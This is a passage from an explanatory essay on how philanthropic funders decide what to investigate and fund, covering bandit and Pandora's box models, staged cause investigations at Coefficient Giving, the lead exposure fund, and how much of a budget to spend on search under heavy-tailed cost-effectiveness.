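- evaluate a programme at random;
- evaluate the programme that currently looks second-best;
- use tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of evaluations and results before each choice.

Evaluating the second-best programme did about as well as tree search, although tree search used 1,000 iterations at every step. After four steps, both had produced over 20% more welfare than never re-evaluating, and after seven steps, over 30% more.

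These policies updated beliefs by Bayes' rule. Naguib also tried versions of the random and second-best policies that treated an effect as zero unless it was statistically significant at the 10% level. The two leading policies beat these versions by around 20% after five steps. Choosing sensibly what to study is therefore not enough if the funder interprets the results badly.

The second-best rule probably works because information is worth most when two options are close, but it ignores how uncertain each option is. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, B ranked second, yet learning C's exact value would be worth about 1.5 units per dollar, compared with 1.15 for learning B's. Naguib's programmes all start with the same amount of evidence, so the rule is less likely to pick the wrong one to study. A funder comparing well-studied programmes with almost unknown ones should account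 for the difference in uncertainty before using the rule.

The model is simple in other ways too. Every programme costs the same and serves a separate population. No new programmes appear, effects have no long-term trend, and the funder can drop a programme and restart it freely. Naguib did not test how the results change under different starting assumptions.

Most importantly, evaluations in the model don't take money away from programmes, so there is none of the usual conflict between exploring and exploiting. If evaluations took 9% of the budget, as information grants did at GiveWell in 2025, and the good done were proportional to the remaining money, a 20% gain would shrink to about 9%, which would still justify the evaluations. Even the best policies did much worse than a funder that always knew the best programme, so better rules might gain more.

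### Evidence from research funding

Funders rarely record their choices in enough detail to test a bandit model. Zhuo (2025), in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, found such records for laboratories that the US National Institutes of Health funded to determine protein structures. In bandit terms, each protein was an option and each experiment was a play. The records cover nearly a million experiments from 2000 to 2015, 98% of which failed.

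The choices of the four largest laboratories looked most like a UCB rule with an extra preference for newer projects. In Zhuo's simulations of other rules, testing every protein a set number of times and then concentrating on the best would have increased one laboratory's total reward by up to 28%. At others, the rule that best described the laboratory's own behaviour was the best of those tested. Greedy rules, which always pick the option that currently looks best, had mixed results. At the laboratory with the 28% gain, a greedy rule would have beaten the actual choices by about 25%, but at another it would have earned only a third of the actual reward. This conflicts with Zhuo's conclusion that greedy rules consistently do worse. The right amount of exploration seems to depend heavily on the particular set of options.

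Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, used the publication records of about 4,400 researchers to see which ways of dividing a budget would have best matched later performance. The best fixed formula set nothing aside for exploration and gave as much as possible to the top performers. The best lottery funded only five people. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados conclude that exploration has to be added as a separate policy goal, and propose a lottery weighted towards researchers with better records.

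That conclusion doesn't follow for a funder that will choose again, because the calculation covers a single round of funding, so no later grant could use anything the funder learned. The calculation also assumes that doubling a researcher's money doubles its effect, which favours concentrating grants whatever the evidence. And it scores researchers by percentile rank, which removes most of the difference between a good career and an extraordinary one. Together, these assumptions made exploration very unlikely to look worthwhile.

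### When to try a neglected option, and when to stop

Suppose a neglected programme has probability p of being m times as good as the best known one, and otherwise does nothing. A trial grant would use a share s of all the money that the funder will ever spend on this choice, and would reveal the truth. If the programme is good, the funder gains m − 1 on its whole budget. If it isn't, the funder loses the share s. The trial is worthwhile when

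$$p > \frac{s}{s + m - 1}$$

With $10 million to spend, a $1 million trial of a programme that might be three times as good is worthwhile if the chance that it is that good is above 4.8%. If a $100,000 trial could settle the question, the chance would only need to be above 0.5%. With no later grants, s is 1, and the chance would need to be above one in three. A programme that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be worth a small grant even when it would be a terrible use of the whole budget.

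The 4.8% threshold assumes a perfect trial. If the $1 million trial would detect a good programme only half the time, the threshold rises to 8.3%. The estimate of p should already be corrected for the optimizer's curse. If several funders will use the result, s should be the trial's share of their combined budgets. Sharing the result lowers the threshold, but it also tempts each funder to wait for another to pay for the trial.

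The decision to stop depends on the number of grants still to come, not on how much the funder has already spent. A single failure can justify quitting late in a programme of grants even if it would not have done so at the start. In the simplest case, with one known and one untested option, the funder should keep using the untested option while its index is above the known option's success rate, then switch permanently, because the funder learns nothing new about the untested option while using the known one.

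At a discount factor of 0.75, the funder stops trying the untested option in the earlier table after a single failure. At least one time in eight, the funder will permanently drop an option that was better than the alternative. Avoiding this mistake would not be worthwhile for that funder, but a more patient funder could reasonably try the option again. The original funder could too, if the charity has since fixed the programme or conditions have changed, because the old result is then weaker evidence of how the programme would perform now.

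## Investigating possible causes in stages

No funder can afford a trial grant in every possible cause. Coefficient Giving has looked into hundreds of causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. It examines many of them briefly and some more closely, then commits large sums to a few.

### From a long list to a fund

According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, staff currently judge a cause on its importance (how many individuals the problem affects, and how badly), its neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and its tractability (whether a philanthropist's money could lead to real progress). These criteria are proxies for cost-effectiveness, which is hard to estimate before anyone knows what there is to fund.

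| Stage | Main questions | Cost | Output | What sends a cause forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow investigation | How big is the problem, what could anyone do about it, and who else is working on it? | About 20 hours, including a few expert interviews | A quick overview | Strength on some combination of the three criteria |
| Medium-depth investigation | Are there enough grants above the funder's bar? | About three months, with many more interviews | A literature review, a possible strategy and a tentative verdict | Enough good grants to justify looking for a leader |
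| Exploratory grants, often part of the medium-depth stage | Who could use money well, and for what? | Around $100,000 each in 2013 | Contacts, proposals and early results | Better opportunities than staff expected |
| Fund | Which grants are best? | A leader, and a budget for several years | Grants | Periodic reviews, after which the fund may grow, become independent or close |

Karnofsky estimated these hours and months in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013), when Coefficient Giving was still part of GiveWell, so current investigations may take more or less time. Even after a cause passes every test, Coefficient Giving sometimes delays work on it until it finds the right person to lead that area.

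Staff vet exploratory grants only lightly. Karnofsky (2013) explained in *Deep Investigations of New Causes* that the organisation had more money than staff time. Fifty projects at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, a fraction of a percent of what Good Ventures expected to give away over its lifetime. He guessed that many of the projects would teach little, and planned to stop following up on those. If $5 million is half a percent of a funder's lifetime giving, the projects need only make the rest about half a percent more effective to justify their cost, even if they do no good directly.

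Published counts give only a rough idea of how many causes get through the stages. An early update from Open Philanthropy mentions ten published shallow investigations and one medium-depth one. A later list from GiveWell has shallow investigations of 26 topics. At least five of these later became programmes or parts of programmes: farm animal welfare, foreign aid, biosecurity, risks from AI, and land use reform. But staff may have been more likely to write up promising causes. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's website listed 12 focus areas, which suggests that well under a tenth of the hundreds of causes got through.

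The procedure has changed considerably since 2013. Coefficient Giving now gives significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it has found hard to judge a few years ahead. As an example, it cites its early support for the YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement for more housing, which has since won major reforms in New York and California. It has also asked outsiders for ideas. Open Philanthropy's *Open Prompt*, written for a prize competition, asked entrants to estimate a problem's size, describe a couple of example grants and list the questions they had not had time to investigate. Coefficient Giving now often raises money for a new cause from several donors at once.

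### Lead exposure, from first grants to a fund

GiveWell began working on lead exposure in 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund*. It was easy to show that the problem was large and neglected. Lead was killing an estimated 1.5 million people a year, mostly in poorer countries, and philanthropists were spending only about $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of what went to tuberculosis or malaria. The effects on education and income were less clear, so Coefficient Giving commissioned new studies of them, according to its *Multidonor funds*.

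The biggest doubt was whether anyone could reduce exposure cheaply on a large scale. To find out, the funders made exploratory grants to Pure Earth, which tested spices in South Asia, and to the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which works on lead in paint. At least one grant was larger than Karnofsky had imagined. Longterm Wiki's *Pure Earth — Support for Reducing Lead Exposure in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* gives $2.13 million for the Pure Earth grant in August 2021, and another published figure is $8 million.

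The results were better than the funders had expected. Lead disappeared from turmeric in Bangladesh, and Malawi introduced a ban that cut the market share of lead paint by 60%. In Georgia, a Pure Earth project with the government cut blood lead levels by 60% over four years. These results are good evidence that governments can reduce exposure, but weaker evidence about what the grants achieved, because the Georgian project came before Coefficient Giving's involvement and the authorities in Bangladesh acted after a 2019 study.

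Open Philanthropy started a programme on lead exposure in October 2023 and began work that year on a four-year strategy. In September 2024, it launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund with $104 million from a group of donors, to be spent by the end of 2027. The fund granted $42 million in its first year, and total annual funding for the problem rose from under $15 million to over $70 million. The fund launched about five years after GiveWell's first work on the problem.

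Learning continued after the fund opened. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) cites a newer estimate of 3.5 million deaths a year, more than twice the figure at launch. In June 2026, Center for Global Development's *Round 2* (2026) announced up to $5 million more for lead research, jointly with Coefficient Giving. Importance is supposed to be the easiest of the three criteria to assess early, but the estimate for lead was still changing by a factor of two after the commitment.

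### Which cause to investigate first

Suppose a funder has a list of causes and can investigate them one at a time. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows the odds of each possible reward in a box, and can pay a fee to open it and see which reward it holds. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. Here the boxes are causes, and the fee is the cost of an investigation. The reward is how much more good a fund in that cause would do than whatever the funder would otherwise support.

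Each box has a reservation value, z. This is the reward Pandora would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. At that point, the cost of inspection equals the expected gain above z:

$$c = E\big[\max(v - z,\, 0)\big]$$

Here c is the cost of inspecting the box and v is the unknown reward. The best plan is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value next and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

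Suppose two causes each cost 2 to investigate. The first has a 10% chance of being worth 100, and the second has a 50% chance of being worth 30. Otherwise, each is worth nothing extra.

$$0.1\,(100 - z) = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; z = 80 \qquad\qquad 0.5\,(30 - z) = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; z = 26$$

The funder should start with the first cause, although it is worth only 10 on average and the second is worth 15. If the funder starts with the second, it will investigate the first as well, whatever it finds, because even a reward of 30 is far below 80. If it starts with the first, it has a 10% chance of finding the reward of 100, in which case it can skip investigating the second.

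Starting with the first cause, the long shot, saves only a little. It is worth 19.7 on average, compared with 19.5 for starting with the second, because there is a 10% chance of saving 2. Including the long shot at all matters much more, since investigating only the second cause is worth 13.

The reservation value depends only on the chance and size of rewards above z, not on how bad the bad outcomes are. Spreading out a cause's possible rewards without changing their average can therefore raise its place in the queue but never lower it. Weitzman concluded that unlikely but very large payoffs should be "prime candidates for early investigation". A funder that already has a cause worth 30 should still look into the first cause, but not the second.

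Weitzman points out that the rule can fail when the searcher can't open every box, which is usually true of a funder with hundreds of causes on its list. If the funder has time for only one investigation, for example, it should instead choose the second cause, which is worth 13 after costs, compared with 8 for the first. The rule can also fail when opening one box reveals something about the others. A close look at lead paint laws might show how readily governments regulate other pollutants, which would be a reason to investigate those laws sooner.

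Pandora also has to open a box before she can choose it. In this example, a funder that could commit to a cause without investigating it would do better by investigating the first cause and, if it disappoints, funding the second without investigating it. That plan is worth 21.5. Investigating the second cause is a waste because, even if it turns out badly, the funder is no worse off than with its alternative. The investigation becomes worthwhile again if a failed commitment would leave the funder more than 4 worse off. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, report that finding the best plan when inspection is optional is computationally hard in general. However, a searcher who decides in advance which boxes to inspect before choosing them can always get at least 80% of the best possible result.

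### Why a cheap first look helps

Weitzman's model leaves out research that one can abandon halfway. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a later extension, by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which each box takes several stages to open. Each box has a reservation value for the stage it has reached, and the searcher always works on the box with the highest value.

Suppose the investigation of the first cause splits into a shallow look that costs 0.2 and a deeper one that costs 1.8. Half the time, the shallow look shows that the cause is worthless. Otherwise, the cause's chance of being worth 100 rises to 20%. The funder pays for the deeper look only half the time, so the average cost falls from 2 to 1.1 and the initial reservation value rises from 80 to 89. If the cause passes the shallow look, its reservation value rises to 91, and the funder should go straight on to the deeper look.

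### How much money a cause could absorb

Equally cost-effective causes can differ greatly in how much money they can usefully absorb. *In current EA, scalability matters* argues that when funding is plentiful, a less cost-effective opportunity can be better than a more cost-effective one if it can absorb more money. Suppose a funder's bar is 10 units of good per dollar. Funding a cause that yields 20 units per dollar but can absorb only $1 million does 10 million units more good than spending the same money at the bar. Funding one that yields 12 units per dollar and can absorb $100 million does 200 million units more. Both are worth funding, but if each takes three months of staff time to investigate, the funder should investigate the larger one first.

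A related proposal combines the current estimate, the room for funding and the uncertainty. Suppose that, after an investigation, the funder will give a cause money in proportion to its cost-effectiveness, V. The total good done is then proportional to V multiplied by itself. If the current estimate is v, and the funder expects the investigation to move it with a standard deviation of s, the expected result is

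$$E[V^2] = v^2 + s^2$$

A familiar cause with an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 104. A less familiar one with an estimate of 8 and a standard deviation of 8 scores 128, so the funder should investigate it first, despite its lower estimate. Doubling the amount of money a cause could absorb at any given level of cost-effectiveness would double its score.

The formula treats a cost-effectiveness of −8 as being as good as +8, although the funder would give a cause at −8 nothing. Assuming a normal distribution, correcting this lowers the second score only to 123, but the error grows as the estimate gets closer to zero. More seriously, a cause with an estimate of 12 and no uncertainty would score 144 and come first, although the funder would learn nothing by investigating it. That ranking makes sense only if the funder refuses to support anything it has not investigated. A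 funder without such a rule should rank causes by s² alone, multiplied by the room for funding, because it could expect v² without investigating. Either kind of funder should subtract the cost of the investigation.

### Good causes that fail a shallow look

A shallow look of twenty hours is short enough that it will reject some good causes. In the staged example, suppose it wrongly rejects 30% of them. A funder with 110 units of effort and a long list of similar causes could investigate 55 fully and expect to find 5.5 good ones, or put 100 through both stages and expect to find 7. The shallow stage is worth having as long as it wrongly rejects less than about 45% of the good causes. A funder with only one or two candidates and plenty of time should skip the shallow look if its error rate is 30%.

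Shallow investigations seem especially likely to underestimate tractability, because people don't mention their best ideas to a funder that is only looking around. Karnofsky (2014), in *The Importance of Committing to Causes*, recalls that during a shallow investigation of labour mobility, the migration economist Michael Clemens came forward with projects to fund only after the organisation said it intended to pay for work in the area. The same thing happened with a criminal justice team at the Pew Charitable Trusts, which had not mentioned in a first conversation that it was seeking money. This seems a better reason to discount early judgements of tractability than the general difficulty of prediction, since it suggests those judgements are too low on average.

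A funder can also revise its priorities after a shallow look at a cause. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists conversations about AI risk going back to February 2011. Under an early Coefficient Giving staffing plan, one employee was to investigate biosecurity and geoengineering in relative depth, while AI was among several causes due for a shallower look. AI later became a focus area, but geoengineering was not on the 2025 list. A funder can make such reversals easier by recording why it set each cause aside and what would make it reconsider.

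In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection*, an August 2014 interview, Karnofsky said he would hesitate to call a cause missing from his team's list a bad one to work in, partly because the team could look into only so many. Climate change ranked low for a philanthropist because so much money was already going into it, but he thought it was still a good choice for a talented person.

### Investigations that never end in a decision

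There is always another cause to look into, and comparing causes fairly seems to require studying them all to the same depth. In 2014, Karnofsky's team was trying to pause its work on criminal justice, where it had already made grants, so it could bring its work on other causes to a similar level. Open Philanthropy started exploring causes in 2012 and chose its first focus areas in 2015 and 2016.

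Weitzman's stopping rule helps here, especially once it includes delay. If a reward is worth only a fraction β as much when it arrives after an investigation, the reservation value solves

$$c = \beta\,E\big[\max(v - z,\, 0)\big] - (1-\beta)\,z$$

Suppose each investigation takes a year and each year of delay reduces the reward by 10%. The reservation value then falls from 80 to about 37 for the first cause, and from 26 to about 21 for the second. A funder that has already found a cause worth 40 should stop and fund it, although it would have investigated the first cause, a long shot, if the investigation took no time. Delay particularly reduces the value of investigating long shots because the funder is certain to lose a year of benefits from the cause it has already found, in return for a small chance of finding a better one.

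This assumes that the funder does nothing for the cause it has found until the search is over. If it can start making grants for that cause while other staff keep looking, it avoids most of the loss from delay. For a funder with enough staff, that seems better than either stopping the search or waiting for it to finish.

### Commitment and later evidence

Coefficient Giving commits to a new cause for several years and can then be slow to act on bad news. Open Philanthropy acknowledged early on that changing focus areas can be very costly. In the 2014 interview, Karnofsky expected the list of focus areas to stay much the same for at least two to three years, but wasn't confident that it would last ten. Grantees will have hired people, and the leader of a fund knows its subject better than anyone else in the organisation but also has the most to lose from closing it, so may be the least inclined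 to say that the cause has disappointed.

Karnofsky argues for committing anyway because it is the only way to learn certain things. His team first asked a wide range of people for the best giving opportunities they knew of, and often heard that the question was too broad. Asking about particular causes produced better conversations but still few projects ready for funding. When the team told Steven Teles, an academic who advised it on criminal justice, that it wanted to make some initial grants, he quickly introduced two researchers who needed funding. More proposals followed from other groups. Karnofsky thinks this happened because people are reluctant to put effort into working out a proposal until they think someone will fund it.

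Some readers had complained that his team ignored the value of information, because it was funding direct work rather than studies of which causes were best. He replied that offering money was also a way of investigating, and a faster one than commissioning research that might take years. The evidence for this is a handful of the team's own experiences, and criminal justice was a favourable test because the team had picked it for its good odds of producing projects quickly. But the pattern is plausible, and it limits what study beforehand can achieve. Coefficient Giving says commitment also has benefits unrelated to learning, because it attracts better staff, lets grantees plan ambitiously and encourages other funders to join in.

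When new evidence arrives during a funding commitment, the time remaining determines how much better another cause must be to justify switching. Suppose closing a fund and starting another loses a year's worth of good. With five years left, another cause would have to be more than 25% better. With two years left, it would have to be more than twice as good. When the commitment ends, any real improvement is enough, because the funder has to decide what to do next anyway. A fixed end date, like the Lead Exposure Action Fund's at the end of 2027, gives grantees several years of security and still guarantees a point at which the funder can change course without that loss. For that to work, the funder has to finish its review before it promises the next round of money.

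## How much effort to spend on searching and comparing

Weitzman's rule determines which cause to investigate next and when to stop. Someone planning a research budget also needs to decide roughly what share of their money and labour to spend on finding and comparing options rather than on acting. That share depends mostly on how quickly the best option found improves as the search gets longer.

### The best split under a power law

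Suppose a funder has a budget B. Evaluating an option costs c and reveals its exact cost-effectiveness. The funder spends a share s of the budget on evaluation, then spends the rest on the best option it found.

Suppose also that cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution, the standard power law. The chance that an option is at least x times as good as the worst one is 1/xᵃ, where a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. It takes about xᵃ looks to find one option that good, so the best of n options is roughly n^(1/a) times as good as the worst. The total good done is then

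$$(1-s)B \times k\left(\frac{sB}{c}\right)^{1/a}$$

where k is a constant. More looking raises the second factor and lowers the first. The product is highest when

$$\frac{1}{a\,s} = \frac{1}{1-s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{1}{1+a}$$

| Tail exponent | Doubling the looks multiplies the best find by | Best share for search | Good done with a 10% share, relative to the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
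| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 33% | 74% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 25% | 88% |

The best share of the budget to spend on looking doesn't depend on the size of the budget or the cost of a look. Suppose the whole budget would pay for 1,000 looks and the exponent is 1.5. The funder should look at 400 options and can expect the best to be about 145 times as good as the worst. Spending the remaining 60% on that option does 29 times as much good as putting the whole budget into one picked at random. The exact share matters much less than doing a serious search, since spending anywhere from 20% to 60% on looking achieves at least 84% of the maximum.

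A funder that can stop at any time should also consider how good its best find so far is. With enough money left for 600 looks, it should stop as soon as it has an option more than about 113 times as good as the worst. *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) compares a Pareto distribution with a thin-tailed one that has the same mean. Under the Pareto distribution, the searcher is willing to keep going, and to pay to widen the search, with a better option already in hand than under the thin-tailed one.

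The tail also affects where to search. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) shows that when the aim is to find the largest single draw from several Pareto-like sources, the tail exponent determines which source is best in a long enough search. For example, suppose options in one field have an average value of 15 and a tail exponent of 3, while those in another have an average value of 3 and an exponent of 1.5. The second field is the better place to search if one can examine more than about 130 options.

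### The split under a lognormal

For any distribution, s / (1 − s) should equal the percentage by which 1% more searching improves the expected best find, where s is the share of effort spent searching. For a power law with tail exponent a, that percentage is always 1/a. A lognormal distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its tail gets thinner further out, so the percentage shrinks as the search proceeds.

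80,000 Hours gives a standard deviation of 0.73 for the base-10 logarithm of cost-effectiveness among interventions in the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*. If cost-effectiveness is lognormally distributed with that spread, examining 600 interventions instead of 300 raises the expected cost-effectiveness of the best one found by about 40%, while examining 500,000 instead of 250,000 raises it by about 26%. The best share of the budget to spend on search therefore falls as the budget grows, from 37% if the whole budget would pay for examining 100 interventions to 33% for 1,000, 30% for 10,000 and 25% for a million.

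Its other datasets give different standard deviations. The figure for education programmes in poor countries is 0.5, which implies a share of about 26% when the budget would pay for 1,000 looks. The figure for the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities* is 0.96, which implies about 38%.

### The case for spending more than half

One researcher has argued for much more searching than this, in a report written in 2022 and published in 2025. Its main claim is that people trying to do good, individually and as a community, should spend over half their effort looking for new projects rather than working on known ones. Two further claims concern comparing projects that people already know about:

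- If k projects look equally good and their values are uncorrelated, evaluating each one is as important as carrying out the winner, so effort should be split evenly across all k + 1 tasks. With 100 projects, about 1% would go on direct work.
- If the projects are strongly correlated, comparing them matters much less, but direct work should still get only something like 1/√k or 1/log k of the effort. With 100 projects, that is 10% or 22%.

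The researcher gave the first claim a 45% chance of being true and the other two 40% each. The estimated chance that a claim was true and that the model's explanation for it was mostly right was 20% to 25%. The report also warns that it exaggerates the importance of searching by concentrating on power laws and setting lognormals aside.

In the simple model above, a share over half requires an exponent below 1. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean. Taken literally, the model would then give an option picked at random infinite expected value, so a funder maximising expected value would have no reason to search.

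The researcher replies that the true distribution may have a finite mean even if a power law without one approximates it well. That is a reasonable description, but the claim still fails. Suppose a funder plans to spend 70% of its budget on search and 30% on action. When the mean is finite, each additional option examined adds less to the expected value of the best one found. Spending 30% on search would therefore find an option at least three-sevenths as good, on average, as spending 70% would. The funder could then put the other 70% into that option and expect to do at least as much good as under the original plan. The same argument applies to any search share above half and any distribution with a finite mean, as long as every option costs the same to examine and the best one found can use all the money.

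The even split runs into the same problem. If properly evaluating each of nine projects takes 10% of the budget, evaluating all nine leaves 10% to spend on the best one. Evaluating only five leaves 50%. The best of those five is on average at least five-ninths as good as the best of all nine, so with five times as much money it does at least 2.8 times as much good.

The report estimates that the effective altruism community was spending 9% to 12% of its resources on cause prioritization. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives similar figures. About 10% of the most engaged members' work in 2019 was on cause prioritization, and 6% of funding went to a broader category that also included building the movement. None of these figures measures the share in the model, which also includes comparing interventions within a cause.

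*Doing Prioritization Better* counted the equivalent of about 222 full-time staff across ten organisations, of whom 89% compared options within a cause, 9% compared causes and 2% compared interventions across causes. At $100,000 each, 80,000 Hours' rough value for a year's work, they would cost $22 million a year. Adding GiveWell's $39 million of information grants gives $61 million, or about 8% of the $750 million that Open Philanthropy alone was giving away each year. This leaves out grantees' own searching, but the true share is probably well below anything in the table.

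### What the data imply about tails

The power law that Dickens fitted to health interventions in *charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* had an exponent of 1.11. If the estimates are typically off by 100%, the exponent rises to about 1.8, and the standard deviation of the lognormal falls from 0.73 to about 0.59.

| Curve | Best share, estimates taken at face value | Best share if estimates are typically off by 100% |
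|---|---|---|
| Power law | 47% | 36% |
| Lognormal, budget for 1,000 looks | 33% | 29% |

The choice of curve affects what a long search could find much more than it affects the share. In *Unravelling the Mystery of Distributions of Impact*, the charity analysts SoGive fitted a lognormal to power-law data up to the 99th percentile. At the 99.9th percentile, the power law was 189 times higher than the lognormal. That gap depends on the power law's exponent, and SoGive's simulation must have used a very heavy tail. With an exponent of 1.11, a lognormal matched to the average and spread of the power law's logarithms gives a gap of about 13 times, which is still large.

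There are theoretical reasons to expect cost-effectiveness to have a heavy tail, but not an unlimited one. Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* gives an example of 1,000 charities that each save between 1 and 100 lives at a cost of between $1,000 and $100,000, with the two numbers independent of each other. A few of these charities save far more lives per dollar than the rest because they happen to be cheap. Over the middle of the range, lives saved per dollar roughly follow a power law with an exponent of about 1. But no charity in the example can save more than 100 lives per $1,000, which is about 43 times the mean, so Founders Pledge's claim that the top 0.1% are about 100 times as good as the average must be wrong. A real search would probably also reach the end of the tail, but nobody knows where that is.

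The best measurements of a tail with the noise removed come from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied about 1,500 Bing experiments, which typically involved around 20 million users each. It modelled each result as a true effect plus random error of known size, and estimated the tail of the true effects. The exponents were between 0.84 and 1.32 for four short-run measures of success, and about 4 for two long-run measures of user engagement. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, so the effects of the same changes to the same product had very heavy tails on the short-run measures and much thinner ones on the long-run measures. A charitable funder may see a similar difference between measures of how many people take up a programme and measures of how much better off they are.

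### When a look can mislead

The discussion so far has assumed that each look reveals an option's true value. In practice, estimates contain errors, so the option that looks best tends to be worse than its estimate, which is known as the optimizer's curse. 80,000 Hours used a correction devised by the researcher Greg Lewis to adjust the estimates for the best interventions in *Disease Control Priorities*. These interventions are about half as good as they look if estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with true values, and about one-fiftieth as good if the correlation is 0.5.

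For the lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.73, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of estimated and true values lowers the best share from 33% to 21% when the budget would pay for 1,000 looks. The funder gains less from a longer search because much of the apparent improvement is luck. The share also falls to 21% if the logarithms of the options' true values have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, because most of what makes one option good makes the others good too. Under a power law, error hardly changes the share as long as the error has a thinner tail than the true values, because the most extreme estimates then mostly belong to options that really are extreme.

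A funder can reduce error by spending more on each evaluation, but it can then afford fewer of them. Azevedo and colleagues found that many small tests are best when the distribution of effects has a tail exponent below 3, because small tests are enough to spot the rare enormous successes that account for most of the gains. When the exponent is above 3 and the supply of test subjects is limited, a few large tests are better. They calculated that Bing could run 20% more experiments with the same users and gain about 18% more from experimenting.

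In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) found that Netflix should also run many more, smaller tests, although they modelled the effects of the ideas tested with thin-tailed normal distributions. They also showed that with a fixed number of users, extra ideas to test eventually become worthless. The case for smaller tests assumes that tests use no resources except the users they occupy, so it is weaker for field trials of health programmes, which have large fixed costs, but it applies well to desk research and short pilots.

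Choosing badly does more damage when some options are harmful. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the reasons for expecting a few enormously good interventions are also reasons to expect a few enormously harmful ones. For example, a team that takes on an important problem may keep a more competent team from doing so, and the harm could be as large as the good it hoped to do. In 80,000 Hours' data on US social policies, the harmful programmes did $8 of damage per dollar on average, and the worst 2.5% of them did $140. Someone picking at random would get about $16 of benefit per dollar, compared with $22 if they could first screen out the harmful programmes.

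If every look were accurate, the funder would never choose a harmful option, and the best share would stay the same. When looks are unreliable, the possibility of harm is a reason to check the leading candidates more carefully before spending heavily on them. Kokotajlo and Oprea add that stopping someone else's very harmful project would be one of the best interventions, which gives researchers more to search for.

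### What raises or lowers the share

Limited room for funding can raise or lower the best share of the budget to spend on search. Suppose each option can absorb only 1% of the budget, so the funder has to fund many options, starting with the best. The last dollars spent on action then go to options much worse than the best one, which makes a longer list more valuable. If the options' values follow a power law with exponent a, the best share for search rises from 1/(1 + a) to about 1/a, or from 40% to 67% when a is 1.5. This is a better argument for spending over half the budget on search than an infinite mean is.

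The argument reverses if the funder already has a good option that can take all its money. Suppose that option yields 10 units of good per dollar, each investigation costs $50,000, and one investigation in 100 finds an option that yields 20 units per dollar. If the new option can absorb $10 million, an investigation adds 1 million units on average, while spending the $50,000 on the existing option would produce 500,000, so the funder should keep looking. If the new option can absorb only $1 million, an investigation adds 100,000 units on average, and the funder should stop.

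Funders who share their findings may search too little, because each is tempted to leave the searching to others. Suppose ten equal funders share everything they learn and the exponent is 1.5. Together they should still spend 40% of their money on search. But if each counts only the good done with its own money, each will spend about 6%, and the group will do less than half as much good as it could. A small organisation whose findings guide many other funders can reasonably spend its whole budget on research.

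Earlier searches reduce the share of the budget worth spending on new ones, provided that their results are public and still accurate. If repeating the earlier searches would cost 40% of today's budget, the best share for new ones falls from 40% to 16%. If repeating them would cost two-thirds of the budget, the funder should do no more searching.

Because findings stay useful, the right share to spend on search also changes over a funder's life. A new funder with ten years of grants ahead might spend most of its first year or two on search, even if the right share for the whole decade is 30%. A funder near the end of its life, or one in a field that others have already searched thoroughly, could be right to spend less than 10%. New technology or a sudden increase in funding would be a reason to raise the share again, since the options already found may no longer be the best or may not be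 able to use all the money.

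## What further research on global priorities is worth

Global priorities research is the study of which problems and interventions most deserve resources. 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research* separates foundational work from applied work, though the two overlap. Foundational research addresses general questions, mostly in philosophy and economics, such as how much weight to give future generations. Applied research addresses what people should fund or do now, such as whether climate change or pandemics pose the bigger threat, or whether a neglected problem deserves more study.

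Whether a donor should pay for one more report or one more philosopher depends on which decisions the extra work would change, so knowing the best overall share of effort to spend on searching isn't enough to decide. The effect on decisions is much easier to estimate for a report written for a particular funder than for a philosophy paper.

### A report for one funder

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that does a lot of applied work for funders. In 2023 it published a method for valuing that work, Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders*. The method needs five estimates:

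1. the chance that the researchers find a funder, recommend a change and persuade the funder to make it;
2. the money the funder could move each year;
3. the good that this money does now, and the good it would do after the change;
4. the years of credit, meaning how long the funder would have taken to make the same change without the report;
5. the cost of the project, including the time spent finding the funder.

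In the first example, a funder spends $1 million a year on programmes that cost $20,000 per DALY averted, and a report could direct it to one that costs $250. The report has a 90% chance of recommending a change, and the funder then has a 30% chance of acting on it, so the overall chance of a change is 27%. The project takes 2.5 staff eight weeks, after someone has spent a quarter of a year finding the funder. Each staff member costs $181,000 a year. Rethink Priorities counts one year of the resulting benefit and concludes that the project costs about $88,000 and averts DALYs at about $89 each.

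The stated inputs give a higher cost:

$$\Big(2.5 \times \tfrac{8}{52} \times \$181{,}000\Big) + (0.25 \times \$181{,}000) \approx \$115{,}000$$

Rethink Priorities gives this figure itself for its second example, which has the same staffing.

The explanation of the benefits is also wrong, although the total is about right. Rethink Priorities writes that if the funder changes course, it goes from averting about 13 DALYs to averting about 1,026. But $1 million averts 50 DALYs at the old price and 4,000 at the new one. The smaller figures are these numbers multiplied by 27% and then by 95%. The 95% is not among the listed inputs and may be the chance of finding the funder. Anyone who accepted the explanation and multiplied by 27% again would undervalue the report by almost three-quarters.

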